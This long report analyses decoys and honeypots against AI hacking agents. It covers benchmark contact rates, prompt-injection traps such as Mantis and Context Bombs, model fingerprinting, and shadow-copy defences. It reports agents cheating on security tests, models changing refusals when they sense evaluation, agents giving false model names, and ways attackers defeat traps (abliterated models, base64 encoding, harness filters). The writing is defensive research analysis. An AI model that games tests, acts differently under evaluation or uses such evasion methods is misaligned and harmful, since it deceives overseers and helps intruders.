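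The examples with named models are less convincing than the percentages. According to the white paper, Kimi K2.5 correctly flagged two lines as decoys but then attacked a third line, which was also a trap. Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a trap after writing that nothing in the text looked like deliberate bait. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that a very old version of Apache might belong to a honeypot and decided to probe it, but Kahlhofer and colleagues had classified that version as a real weakness. None of the three shows a model attacking a planted trap it had identified. A fourth example does show this. In it, an unnamed model described passwords.txt as an obvious honeypot and marked it for attack.

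The white paper does not specify whether a model had to suspect the trap itself to be counted. If suspecting any line was enough, the 73.4% includes cases like Kimi's, in which the model flagged some lines and attacked a different one. A model that mentions traps in 98% of its answers is also likely to identify some correctly by chance.

Horizon3.ai's strongest claim is that recognizing a trap had essentially no bearing on whether a model would resist it. It bases this on a rank correlation of 0.08 across the 21 models between how often each one mentioned traps and how often it attacked them. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.36 to 0.49, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. The correlation also compares different models, but testing whether recognition affects behaviour would require comparing the same model's answers with and without suspicion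 of the trap.

There is no equivalent figure for humans, because Honeyquest recorded people's marks, not their thoughts. Someone who suspected a trap but decided it was worth a look would count as having fallen for it. Tularosa suggests that people do this too, since participants who knew deception was possible selected more decoys as targets. Attacking a suspected decoy can be reasonable if the attacker wants to find out what it is, or if an alert carries no penalty.

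### Diversion from real targets

A decoy can also protect real assets by drawing attention away from them. Kahlhofer and colleagues tested this by showing people a real weakness once on its own and once with a trap beside it. Across 216 pairs of answers, people marked the weakness for attack 87 times without the trap and 68 times with it, a drop of 22%. The drop was statistically significant overall (*p* = 0.0013) and for two of the five traps individually, a header with a fake developer token and one that pointed to a fake server address.

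The models showed no such drop. They marked the real weakness 9.9% more often when a trap was present, but the difference was not statistically significant. Horizon3.ai's explanation is that an AI agent working in parallel takes both the bait and the real target. The test cannot support this, because each model only answered a question in a single reply and did not attack anything. A low threshold for marking weaknesses could also produce the same result. Someone who makes only one or two marks may mark the trap instead of a real weakness, but marking everything promising avoids that choice.

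An agent in a live attack can take only a limited number of actions, so decoys may still divert it. This seems to have happened in the networks that Singer and colleagues built, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet aimed most of its commands at decoys and stole nothing. Horizon3.ai's advice to stop relying on decoys for misdirection is prudent, but a questionnaire can't establish that misdirection fails against agents that must spend time on each target.

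### How the two tests differed

Kahlhofer and colleagues told people to mark their next move rather than every possible move, which discourages extra marks. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes the models' task as marking the lines that looked worth attacking and those that looked like traps. If the models' prompt didn't ask for a single next move, part of the difference in threshold between people and models comes from the instructions.

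The human participants faced no penalty for extra marks. Nobody scored their answers or told them whether they were right, and some said afterwards that they thought it better to mark too much than too little. Neither Horizon3.ai nor hrbrmstr mentions a penalty for the models. In a real intrusion, touching one decoy can end the attack, so a cautious intruder would leave doubtful targets alone.

Other researchers have penalized players for attacking decoys. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (Aggarwal, Du and colleagues, 2021) used HackIT, a simulated hacking game in which the player tries to steal files of credit card PINs from a network of 40 systems. The instructions warn that some systems may be deceptive and that attacking one, or copying files from it, brings a penalty. Giving models and people the same penalty in Honeyquest would show whether the models' threshold rises when mistakes are penalized.

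Volunteers gave the human answers in February 2023 and January 2024, many during working hours. Most left a large part of the questionnaire unanswered, while the models answered everything. Three answers from one model are likely to resemble each other, and several models came from the same developers, so the 10,962 decisions provide much less evidence than the same number of independent decisions would.

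Kahlhofer and colleagues published their questions with labels identifying the traps, and a model's training data could have included them. If so, the model should have been better at telling traps from real weaknesses, but the pooled discrimination score shows no sign of this. Familiarity with the questions could still have affected the answers in other ways.

The main limitation is that the models had no tools or memory and gave a single reply to each question. According to hrbrmstr, the researchers chose this design to isolate the models' judgement from planning and tool use, and they call for tests with working agents. An agent in a network has to find a decoy before it can attack it, and it can check its suspicions before it acts, which could lower or raise the contact rate. The researchers also note that their results conflict with Tracebit's AI version of the Tularosa study, in which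 a warning about decoys sharply reduced the agents' success.

### Comparisons in live networks

None of the experiments described so far put people and AI agents in the same live network with the same decoys. Amazon's decoys on the open internet attract both but provide no contact rate for either.

Comparing results from separate networks is unreliable. The Tularosa participants took an average of 12 to 21 minutes to trigger a decoy alert, although half the hosts were decoys. Five of the six models in ARTEX reached a canary in a median of about four minutes or less, in a much larger environment with fewer decoys. The agents may well be faster than people, but a person spends part of the measured time reading the instructions and setting up tools, and the agents started with working credentials for the account.

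The gap looks even wider in the share of commands aimed at decoys, which was a third to a half for the red teamers and about nine in ten for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, Singer and colleagues planted fake credentials that led to their decoys, and the decoys responded to the attacker. The Tularosa decoys never rewarded an attack. Humans and AI agents would both probably spend longer on a decoy if their attack seemed to be working.

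In a fair comparison, both groups would attack identical copies of one network, with the same starting access, instructions and penalty for raising an alert. Some of each group would face no decoys, and the evaluator would record every object each attacker opened. Suppose the agents touched decoys in nine of ten runs and the people in five of ten, but the agents opened 100 objects each and the people 20. In a network of 300 objects with ten decoys, an agent opening objects at random would touch at least one decoy 98% of the time, and a person would do so 50% of the time. The difference in how much each group read could therefore explain the whole gap, even if agents and people were equally good at recognizing decoys.

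## What changes when the attacker expects decoys

An attacker can add a warning about decoys to an AI agent's prompt. Cox (2025), in *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI*, expected even unsophisticated attackers to do this. Contact rates from agents that weren't warned, like those in Tracebit's July study, may therefore not apply to attackers for long.

Agents can differ in what they expect. An uninformed agent gets no information about decoys. A warned agent is told that decoys may be present, but not what they look like. An equipped agent also gets help recognizing them, such as a description of common types or a tool that checks for them. Any of these agents may also conclude that it is in a test.

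### The warned agents in Tracebit's benchmark

Tracebit designed its June benchmark of ten models partly to test how a warning about possible deception changes an agent's behavior. Brucato reports that a warning can "dramatically cut full compromise", while Tracebit, on its page for the same webinar, claims only that a warning can cut full compromise. According to hrbrmstr's summary, the warning sharply reduced the agents' success, with a big drop for Claude Opus 4.7.

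None of these accounts gives the size of the fall for Opus 4.7 or any other model, or reports whether warned agents touched fewer canaries or took longer to reach them. Brucato refers readers to the study's website for a breakdown by model.

The phrase "full compromise" may also make the effect sound larger than it was. In its July study, Tracebit used the phrase for administrator access plus a lasting foothold. In runs without decoys, agents achieved both 36% of the time and administrator access 57% of the time. If the June benchmark used the same definition, a warned agent that took control of the company's account but decided a foothold was too risky would have counted as a failure.

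A fall in a single model's success rate is also weak evidence unless it is very large. If Tracebit divided its 951 runs evenly among ten models and three conditions (no canaries, canaries, and canaries with a warning), each model would have about 32 runs per condition. A difference as large as 16 successes in one condition and 8 in another would then arise by chance about 7% of the time.

Neither Brucato nor Tracebit mentions a group of agents that read the warning in an account without canaries. Such a group would show whether the warning alone hinders an attacker. The Tularosa study of human attackers had one, and its members reported fewer successful exploits than people who were not warned. Cox quotes a participant who faced no decoys but still blamed the failure to find an exploit on "successful deception put into place in the network."

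### The conflict with Horizon3.ai's results

Horizon3.ai's questionnaire seems to contradict Tracebit's result. In *Hacking the Hackers*, models that voiced suspicion of a trap usually attacked anyway, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell for most of the traps. hrbrmstr reports that Horizon3.ai's researchers want follow-up work to find out whether the conflict comes from the environment, the prompts, the kinds of deception or something else.

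The results conflict less than they appear to. Horizon3.ai asked every model to mark traps as well as targets, so they all knew that traps were possible. Without uninformed models for comparison, it could not measure the effect of a warning. Tracebit did vary the warning, but reported its effect on how far the attack got. A warned agent could touch as many canaries as an unwarned one and then give up, which would reduce its success.

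The cost of a mistake could explain much of the remaining difference. Suppose an agent thinks an object is a decoy with probability *q*. A real object is worth *V* to the agent, and touching a decoy costs it *L*. Attacking is worthwhile on average if (1 − *q*)*V* is greater than *qL*, which means:

*q* < *V* / (*V* + *L*)

If there is no penalty for touching a decoy, the agent should attack anything that has some chance of being real, even if it puts *q*, the probability that the object is a trap, at 90%. If the penalty is nine times the value of a real object, it should attack only when *q* is below 10%. Horizon3.ai's questionnaire apparently didn't penalize the model for a wrong mark, so suspicion gave it little reason to hold back. If Tracebit's June prompt asked for stealth, as the July one did, an alert counted against the agent. Models may not calculate like this, but an instruction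 to be stealthy could still make them more cautious.

An agent with tools can also act on its suspicion in more ways than a model that fills in a questionnaire. It can try another route, leave the object for later or stop the attack. Its suspicion also stays in its working memory and can affect later decisions. But a longer attack gives an agent more chances to touch a decoy. The warned professionals in Tularosa selected twice as many decoys as the unwarned ones, so a warning could reduce an AI agent's success while raising its contact rate.

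The wording of the prompt is another possible cause. Cox asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to help him attack a list of cloud resources, and found that a reminder about honeypots reversed its judgement. This was an informal trial with an older model, so it shows only that one sentence can have a large effect. Tracebit also says models tend to agree with whatever researchers show them. A warned agent may read the warning as a hint to find decoys, or as advice to be careful.

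An evaluator could test these explanations in a live range by warning half the agents about decoys and giving the other half an equally long warning that the company watches its logs closely. If both groups became equally cautious, the effect would have little to do with decoys. The evaluator could also end some runs at the first alert and tell the agents in those runs about this rule beforehand. If the consequences of a mistake explain the conflict, the warning about decoys should have the largest effect in those runs.

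### When the attacker knows about decoys

Warning an agent about decoys makes it more suspicious of every object, but knowing how decoys differ from real objects helps it tell them apart. Suppose an oddity is ten times as common among decoys as among real objects. An unwarned agent that thinks 1% of objects are decoys should raise its estimate to 9% when it sees the oddity. A warned agent that starts at 20% should raise its estimate to 71%, and will be just as suspicious of a real object with the same oddity. An agent that knows more about decoys might look for a feature that is 1,000 times as common among them. Seeing that feature would raise an estimate of 1% to 91%, and few real objects would have it.

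*Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested whether knowledge of honeypots helps an AI attacker recognize them, and by how much. The study ran an AI penetration tester with two prompts, only one of which explained known signs of honeypots, and used the same tools, targets and three language models with both. Across eleven network setups and 1,544 attack reports, the explanation raised the share of honeypots that the agents correctly identified from 19% to 97%. For honeypots that imitate industrial equipment, the share rose from 11% to 97%. The agents wrongly called the real service a honeypot only 0.7% of the time.

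The agents in both groups apparently had to label each target as a honeypot, real or absent. If so, even the agents that identified only 19% knew that honeypots were possible, and the comparison measures how much knowledge about honeypots helps agents that have already been warned. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the same clues appeared about equally often in both groups, though only the agents with the fuller prompt interpreted them as deception. They conclude that the framing limited detection, not the evidence. But the fuller prompt also contained a rule for classifying targets, so the 97% partly measures how reliably the models follow a rule.

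Warning an agent about honeypots can by itself produce many more false alarms. In the Honeyval tests, one agent warned that it might face a honeypot reported honeypots almost as often against real applications as against simulated services. Honeyval used different decoys and agents from *Rouxii*, so the difference between their results does not measure the benefit of knowing about decoys.

The 97% applies to three open-source honeypots whose telltale signs researchers have studied for years. Agents would probably do worse with decoys a company built to match its own systems. Cordeiro and colleagues tested decoy hosts but not canary credentials. Recognition is a greater threat to canary credentials, because an agent can judge a credential without using it, whereas it has to connect to a host, and so risk an alert, to judge the host's replies.

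Cordeiro and colleagues also found that attackers could turn some honeypots against their operators. The researchers reported this to the maintainers before submitting the paper. The risk is a good reason to keep decoy software up to date.

An attacker can also use its suspicions to decide which targets to pursue. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a limited budget for using its language model and a pool of 20 hosts, made up of 8 honeypots and 12 genuine, vulnerable machines. Separate detection tools estimated whether each host was real, and the agent used those estimates to choose targets and decide when to abandon them. The researchers report that this helped the agent use its budget effectively to compromise hosts.

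The benefit would probably be smaller in a company, where decoys are rarely 40% of the promising targets. The attacker in the study was also trying to save its budget rather than stay hidden, and the defenders did not respond to alerts. An agent that checks a honeypot and moves on saves money, but the check may already have revealed it. Xie and colleagues provide evidence that suspicion can make an attack more efficient, but not that it makes the attacker harder to detect.

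### How avoidance can help a defender

A decoy that an attacker avoids raises no alert, but the attacker's caution can still protect the network. OpenAI argued this at the Black Hat security conference while discussing how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In a passage quoted in Tracebit's newsletter, OpenAI said that an agent that finds a credential has to wonder whether it will work or trigger an alert. "Uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker," it said, though the passage includes no measurement of this effect.

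Delay gives other defences more time to notice the attack. An attacker may also leave real targets alone because it suspects they are decoys, as some agents did in Tracebit's October study after reading a fake report that labelled real targets as canaries. These benefits depend on the attacker's uncertainty, so defenders gain more from an attacker that is vaguely worried about decoys than from one that knows them well. An equipped agent that almost never mistakes a real service for a decoy would have little reason to leave real services alone.

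The usual measures can hide the benefit. Brucato's 95.9% figure, for instance, apparently excludes failed attacks. The table uses invented numbers to show how such a figure can mislead.

| Outcome per 100 runs | Uninformed | Warned, case A | Warned, case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent takes over the account | 57 | 20 | 20 |
| Takeover with a timely alert | 55 | 18 | 10 |
| Takeover without a timely alert | 2 | 2 | 10 |
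| Share of takeovers with a timely alert | 96% | 90% | 50% |

In case A, the share of takeovers with a timely alert falls from 96% to 90%, but the defender is better off because there are 37 fewer takeovers and those without a timely alert are no more common. In case B, there are also fewer takeovers, but five times as many happen without a timely alert, so the defender has to weigh one change against the other. Readers can distinguish these cases if the evaluator reports both the total number of takeovers and the share of all runs that end in a takeover without a timely alert.

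hrbrmstr suggests that if Tracebit's finding holds up, companies could benefit from disclosing that they use decoys. A company could even announce decoys that it does not have. But a bluff produces no alerts, and attackers may learn to ignore such announcements if many companies make them. Tracebit's warning also came in the instructions that the agents received from their operator. An agent might give less weight to the same sentence if it found it on the victim's website.

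### Agents that believe they are in a test

An agent that believes it is in an authorized exercise has little reason to avoid alerts, so it may touch decoys more often than a covert attacker would. Its contact rate would then be too high. Another agent might treat the range as a puzzle and look for the answer the evaluator expects. If it finds a shortcut, it may never reach the decoys, and its contact rate would be too low.

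Models look for shortcuts in security tests. NIST found that agents working on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, searched the web for published solutions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 solved some challenges this way, GPT-5 more often. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI reported in July 2026 that it had run five models 475 times each in cybersecurity tests and that all five had tried to cheat. An agent can take a shortcut without thinking about whether it is in a test, so these cases do not prove test awareness.

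*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an analysis of 32,170 model responses, provides more direct evidence that signs of a test change how models behave. When a prompt announced that safety researchers were about to review the response, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its written reasoning for the prompts used in this comparison.

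These results concern refusals, but if test awareness affects contact with decoys in a similar way, it could raise one model's contact rate and lower another's, and a ranking of models by caution might not hold outside the range. An evaluator also could not fix this by discarding runs in which the agent writes that it is in a test, because many affected agents would not write that.

No study from 2026 appears to have directly measured how an AI agent's contact with decoys changes when it believes it is in a test. Tracebit told every agent in its July study to act as a red teamer, so that study cannot show the effect. However, the FBI found that criminals who use ARTEX also present their attacks to the model as penetration tests, so an agent committing a real crime may believe it has permission. Tracebit's contact rates may describe such an agent fairly well, but they are a poorer guide to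 one that knows its attack is illegal and is trying to stay hidden.

An experiment could use two ranges with the same routes and decoys. One would look like a working company, and the other would contain obvious signs of a test, such as machine names that include the word "benchmark". Every agent would have the same permission to attack, so a difference in contact rates between the ranges would be evidence that recognizing a test changes how agents treat decoys. This design would be better than telling half the agents that the attack is a real crime, because many models would then refuse, and those that continued would be unrepresentative.

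## Decoys designed to identify or disrupt AI agents

A passive decoy returns a fake key or login page, records the contact and lets the agent continue. An active decoy also contains content meant to change what the agent does next, such as a request for its name or a topic its model refuses to discuss.

Text can do this because an agent's harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) adds the output of each command to everything the model has read so far. The model chooses its next action from the whole text, which can include both the operator's instructions and the contents of a stranger's file. Text that exploits this to redirect a model is called a prompt injection. Criminals use prompt injections against people's AI assistants, and defenders have begun to use them against attackers.

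### Palisade's two tests

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes an early attempt to find AI agents among attackers on the open internet. For about three months, the research group Palisade ran a modified version of Cowrie, the remote-login decoy, at ten internet addresses. The group gave the servers sensitive-sounding domain names and listed them on search engines that hackers use. It also put instructions in the decoy's login banner, its replies to common commands and some of its files.

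Palisade tested whether the visitor followed these instructions, which a person can do but an ordinary attack script cannot. To tell agents from people, it also measured how fast the visitor replied. Agents that Palisade built on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, too fast for someone who has to read and type. Most scripts reply just as fast, so Palisade called a visitor a confirmed AI agent only if it passed both tests.

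The decoy recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight possible AI agents, about one per million attempts. A visitor only had to pass the first test to count as a possible agent. In one session the visitor followed the instructions but often paused for more than 10 seconds, so Reworr and Volkov suspect the visitor was a person.

The tests could also miss agents. Palisade would have counted an agent that ignored the instructions as a script, and an agent that reasoned at length before each command would have replied too slowly to be counted as an agent. One script can make thousands of attempts, so the result does not mean one attacker in a million was an AI agent. Palisade also collected the data well before criminals adopted ARTEX.

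### Agent Provocateur

Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) introduced a newer decoy called Agent Provocateur, a fake web server that the company released in September. When an agent exploring the network connects, the server offers to help it reach its objective and asks for information about the attack, such as which systems the agent plans to target next, and about the machine the agent runs on, such as the username. The server appears to have a language model behind it but is a much simpler program.

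Thinkst claims that agents running on many different models touched these decoys "100% of the time" on its internal ranges. It does not report the number of runs or compare the decoys with an ordinary fake web server, which would also raise an alert at the first connection. The questions are more useful for identifying what has connected. A vulnerability scanner does not explain its plans, so a sensible answer suggests an AI agent. The content of the answer is less reliable, since the agent in one of Thinkst's examples supplied the fingerprint of an SSH key that did not exist.

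### Inferring the model behind an attack

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify an agent's model and harness from the requests it sends to a decoy. Their decoys withhold something valuable until the agent provides information that could help identify it. One imitates an MCP server that holds deployment keys. The agent has to name its model to open a session, then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a rollback note to get the keys.

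They measure how well a request *g* separates attackers by its discriminative power:

δ(*g*) = E[TV(*g*(*A*), *g*(*A*′))]

Here *g*(*A*) is the distribution of answers that an attacker with setup *A* gives, and TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. E is the average over pairs of different setups. A request for a paragraph of prose separates attackers better than a request to open the front page, because models differ in wording and organization but all open a page in much the same way. Nobody can calculate δ directly, so the researchers simulated attacks and had an AI agent revise each decoy to make the models easier to tell apart.

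Agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, often that of a retired model such as GPT-4o. The researchers listed the common false names and accepted the first plausible name not on the list. This method identified the right model in 89% of runs. Using writing style alone identified it in 45–54% of runs, compared with 7% for random guessing among the 15 models. Using style when the agent gave no usable name raised accuracy to 90–92% on the two decoys that collected prose.

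A separate decoy identified the harness, the software that runs the agent, in 92% of runs across four harnesses. One of its methods was to leave a request unanswered for 150 seconds and record when the harness stopped waiting.

An attacker can tell an agent to lie about which model it is. When Pasquini and colleagues gave six models a false name, the models used it in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. Identification by writing style was still 77% accurate. The researchers suggest trusting a declared name only if they have writing samples from that model, which raised the accuracy of the combined method to 79%. However, all three false names belonged to models outside their collection. An agent that falsely claimed to be a model in the collection would pass this check.

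In a cyber range, the evaluator already knows which model is attacking. Identification is more useful on the internet, where decoys like Amazon's attract agents of unknown origin. But asking for a name can also change the attack, which matters in a range. The researchers compared the MCP decoy with a server that used a prompt injection to openly instruct agents to report their model. The decoy obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs, and the injection in none of 30. In the 21 injection runs whose transcripts the researchers could use to check the agents' reactions, every agent recognized the injection, and 12 concluded that the machine was a honeypot or trap. They kept attacking but reported it to their operator.

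### Mantis and CHeaT

Other decoys are meant to stop the attack. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a system that places easily exploited decoys beside a machine's real services. These include a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a login page whose form accepts database commands. Mantis sends its prompt injection only after the agent exploits a decoy, partly because this confirms hostile intent. The researchers also found agents easier to manipulate once they had made some progress. Terminal control codes or HTML comments hide the injection from a human operator who views the decoy's reply.

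Mantis can trap the agent in a loop of pointless actions and feed it large amounts of data, which raises the operator's bill. It can also get the agent to open a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. Hacking back in this way is legally risky, and the researchers tried it only in isolated environments. Thinkst reports that its decoy has similarly gotten agents to download and run code. Mantis was more than 95% effective in simulated attacks, but the attacking agents used 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

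CHeaT, from *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025), was another early system. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes CHeaT's traps as exploiting agents' biases and limited memory. It also summarizes two later systems, AgentSnare and AgentTrap. AgentSnare builds a decoy machine during the attack, and agents given three attempts at each of 15 tasks never compromised the real target. AgentTrap places fake pages beside the vulnerable one, and reduced attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. Both systems leave the real weakness reachable, so they protect it only while the agent chooses the decoy instead.

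### Text that makes a model refuse

Tracebit published the first Context Bombs in July 2026. Each is a short text, planted in a decoy secret, on a topic that the model or its provider refuses to handle. The text doesn't try to give the agent a new goal. Biological topics stopped the Western models, and politically sensitive topics written in Chinese stopped Chinese models that Tracebit reached through Chinese providers. According to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), the researcher ruled out "completely deplorable" material. Tracebit also largely avoided hacking topics, because an agent that has reached the secret is clearly willing to hack.

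Text that stops a model in a short chat usually fails during an attack. By the time the agent opens the secret, it has read tens of thousands of tokens of other material, and the sensitive text is a tiny part of what it has read. Tracebit therefore screened its candidate texts in a small simulated AWS account, where agents came across them during routine administrative work. It discarded most and tested the rest in the full range.

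Across 152 runs, agents completed at least one attack path in 91% of runs without the text and 15% with it. The share that became administrators fell from 57% to 5% overall, and from 93% to zero for Claude Opus 4.8. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 in each condition, so the zero for Claude Opus 4.8 is compatible with a true rate of up to 20%. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, completing an attack path in 80% of runs without the text and 22% with it.

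The runs without the text had no decoys, so the July study cannot separate the effect of the text from the effect of the decoy secret containing it. A better comparison would use the same decoy secret with harmless text of similar length.

### Traps that waste an agent's time

In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* extended the term "context bomb" to nine techniques, most of which work without making the agent refuse. One gives the agent encrypted files that take considerable effort to crack. Another is a password recovery service that makes it wait and retry. A fake security report labels real targets as canaries. Grandstanding is meant to persuade the agent to reveal its access and intentions.

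In the Tracebit study, seven models attacked an AWS account under 11 conditions. The baseline had only ordinary canaries, nine conditions each added one technique, and the last added all nine. The study covers 773 completed assessments, about ten per model in each condition. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 baseline runs and 13 of 70 runs with all nine techniques.

In the baseline, ordinary canaries stopped almost no attacks by themselves. Apparently no defender acted on their alerts, since a run ended only when the agent finished, gave up or ran out of time. A company that responds quickly might stop many of the same attacks, but the study cannot measure this. The result suggests that the text contributed more to the fall in July than the decoy that held it, although the two studies used different models and measures of success.

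The October results exclude refusals and provider blocks, which Tracebit was trying to cause in July, so the two studies are hard to compare. An operator whose model sometimes refuses would succeed less often than the agents in the October baseline.

Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports that the traps cut attack success by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. Attack success fell from 70 of 71 runs to 13 of 70, a drop of 81%, so the 91% must come from a different measure or from some of the models. Townsend's figure is also unrelated to the 91% in the July study, which was the success rate without a Context Bomb.

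Tracebit calculates the cost per objective by dividing all spending on the model, including failed runs, by the number of objectives reached. If agents spend the same per run but reach a tenth as many objectives, this figure rises tenfold while the operator's bill stays the same. Even a higher bill may not discourage criminals who use stolen keys to AI services, like those Amazon observed.

The traps affected the models differently. With all nine techniques in place, GPT-6 Astra's runs took nearly nine times as long, and it reached less than half as many objectives per run. That time includes anything the agent did after its first success, so defenders did not necessarily have nine times as long to prevent the first loss. With only the fake security report, Astra reached objectives sooner than at baseline, perhaps because it doubted the labels and used the report as a list of targets. Some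 agents running on other models believed the report.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

Roh and colleagues tested a defence that lets an attack continue against a harmless copy of the target web application. Before the attack, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 study the application's source code. One lists up to ten places where an attack is likely, and the other designs fake pages and honeytokens. A router, an ordinary program with fixed rules, then monitors each visitor's requests. If a visitor uses a honeytoken, opens a fake page or sends an attack to one of the listed places, the router sends that visitor's later requests to a shadow copy, an isolated clone of the application that holds a fake secret.

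The attackers faced 40 vulnerable web applications from CVE-Bench, an existing set of tests, and 20 new ones that the researchers had not used to design the defence. One attacker was Claude Opus 4.8, and the other was ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows the number of tasks on which an attack succeeded.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application, no defence | Real application, with decoys | Either copy, with decoys |
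| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

On the new tasks, ARTEX never compromised the real application once the decoys were in place, but broke into the shadow copy 12 times. The decoys diverted most of its successful attacks to the copy without making it a much weaker attacker. Nine of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks had no valid ARTEX run with decoys, so the figure of 14 is probably too low. The agent attempted each task only once per condition, so the study can't show whether the decoys also made exploitation somewhat harder.

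The defence depends on catching the attacker early. On CVE-Bench, the router identified ARTEX after a median of 6 requests and 27 seconds. In 2 of 31 runs, attack requests reached the real application before that, but none succeeded. Identification was easier in the test than it would be in practice, because each attacker had its own connection point, so the router never had to tell visitors apart. If an attacker changed its address, the router would treat it as a new visitor and have to identify it again.

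Roh and colleagues did not test a router that simply blocked the visitors it identified, which might protect the application equally well. The copy also feeds false results to the operator. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in 20 of these it had no working exploit. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. Both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, so the warning alone does not explain the difference.

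### Measuring an agent or intervening against it

An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should run at least one test without active decoys. On the 20 new tasks, ARTEX would score 75% without the defence and 0% with it. The model and its attack software are the same in both cases, so the 0% measures how well the defence protects those applications. A developer who used the 0% as evidence that the model is safe would badly underestimate what it could do to an undefended target.

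Active decoys also distort detection measures. If a Context Bomb stops an agent at the first secret, the agent never reaches the other decoys, which lowers their contact rates. A trap that keeps an agent busy can lengthen the lead time because it both raises an alert and delays the critical action.

The cleanest design has three arms, each with its own score. Runs without decoys measure how far the agent gets, and runs with passive decoys measure contact with the decoys and lead time. Runs with active decoys measure the effect of the intervention, which is the difference from the passive arm. Neither of Tracebit's studies had all three arms. The July study compared active decoys with no decoys, and the October study compared active decoys with passive ones.

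Evaluators need to treat refusals differently depending on when they occur. A decoy cannot cause a refusal that comes before the model has read it, but a refusal just after reading may be the effect under study. Suppose 20 agents read an active decoy, then 8 refuse to continue, 6 fail for other reasons and 6 succeed. The success rate is 30%, but it rises to 50% if the evaluator drops the refusals. If the success rate in the passive arm is 90%, dropping them shrinks the measured effect of the decoy from 60 to 40 percentage points.

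When a decoy is a shadow copy of the real target, the evaluator can use the same automatic scoring on both, as Roh and colleagues did with ARTEX. Success on the real target then measures protection. The agent's remaining ability can be estimated from success on either the target or the copy, but only roughly, because the decoys also use up the agent's time.

### How long active decoys may last

A Context Bomb that relies on refusal works only if the model or its provider still refuses. In the run Tracebit shows, the DeepSeek service halted with the error "Content Exists Risk", which suggests that the provider's filter stopped the attack. An attacker who downloads an open model and runs it elsewhere would avoid that filter. Thinkst has released such decoys but doubts that they are a long-term solution, because it expects real attackers to use models without guardrails.

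This objection is strong, although guardrails differ by topic. Criminals choose DeepSeek's Flash models partly because those models will carry out attacks, but a model that will hack may still refuse to discuss biological weapons. Attackers can also use an abliterated model, one altered to remove its refusals. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* describes a new text that stopped both Qwen3.8-27B and an abliterated version without relying on a refusal.

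Removing refusals may also damage a model. Across 82 attacks, versions with refusals removed ("abliterated") gained administrator access in 2.3% of runs, compared with 20.5% for the original. These percentages fit 1 of 43 runs and 8 of 39, and a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But the test covered only one fairly small model, and attackers can choose a stronger one that never had the relevant guardrail.

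An attacker can also change the harness so that it screens each file before the main model reads it, or restarts a stopped agent with a note to avoid the secret that stopped it. Tracebit publishes its texts on GitHub, so a filter could search for their exact wording. Encoding the texts in base64, a standard way of rewriting data as plain characters, would defeat the simplest filters. Tracebit found that the encoded texts still worked in about 90% of cases.

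Prompt-injection traps can lose their value quickly. In Palisade's laboratory tests, a message posing as an important note from the user diverted the GPT-4o agents every time. Two years later, *Say Shibboleth* used a message in the same style to ask newer models for their names and never got a true one. The requests were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but a defender who relied on the older result would have revealed the honeypot and learned nothing. Pasquini and colleagues call deception a depreciating asset and use their automated design process to produce replacements.

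Traps that waste time can work even if the agent obeys no planted instruction, so training models to resist prompt injection may not defeat them. However, they work only while the agent keeps trying. In one October run, GLM recognized that a decoy service was effectively endless, with 825 pages repeating the same six fragments. An operator could tell the agent to abandon any task that stops producing results. The shadow copy depends less on what the agent believes, because the router acts on the agent's requests. Roh and colleagues did not test an attacker that changes its identity or has a procedure for detecting deception.

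## Whether test results hold in enterprise networks

The published contact rates come from networks with at most a few hundred objects, no employees and usually nobody on call. A company's network is much larger and changes every week. Its staff and software open files all day, and attackers choose their own models and instructions. Each of these differences could change the contact rate, the lead time or the number of false alerts.

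### Size and density

If a test range has 300 objects and ten of them are decoys, an agent that reads 50 objects at random has an 84% chance of touching at least one decoy. In a company network with 30,000 objects and ten decoys, the same 50 reads have a less than 2% chance of touching one. The company would need 1,000 decoys to match the range's density.

Some companies plant thousands of decoys. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, reported in August 2025 that it had deployed tens of thousands of canary tokens. Help Net Security's *Product showcase*, which promotes the decoys of the security company GitGuardian, describes placing fake AWS keys on several thousand laptops through companies' existing device-management software.

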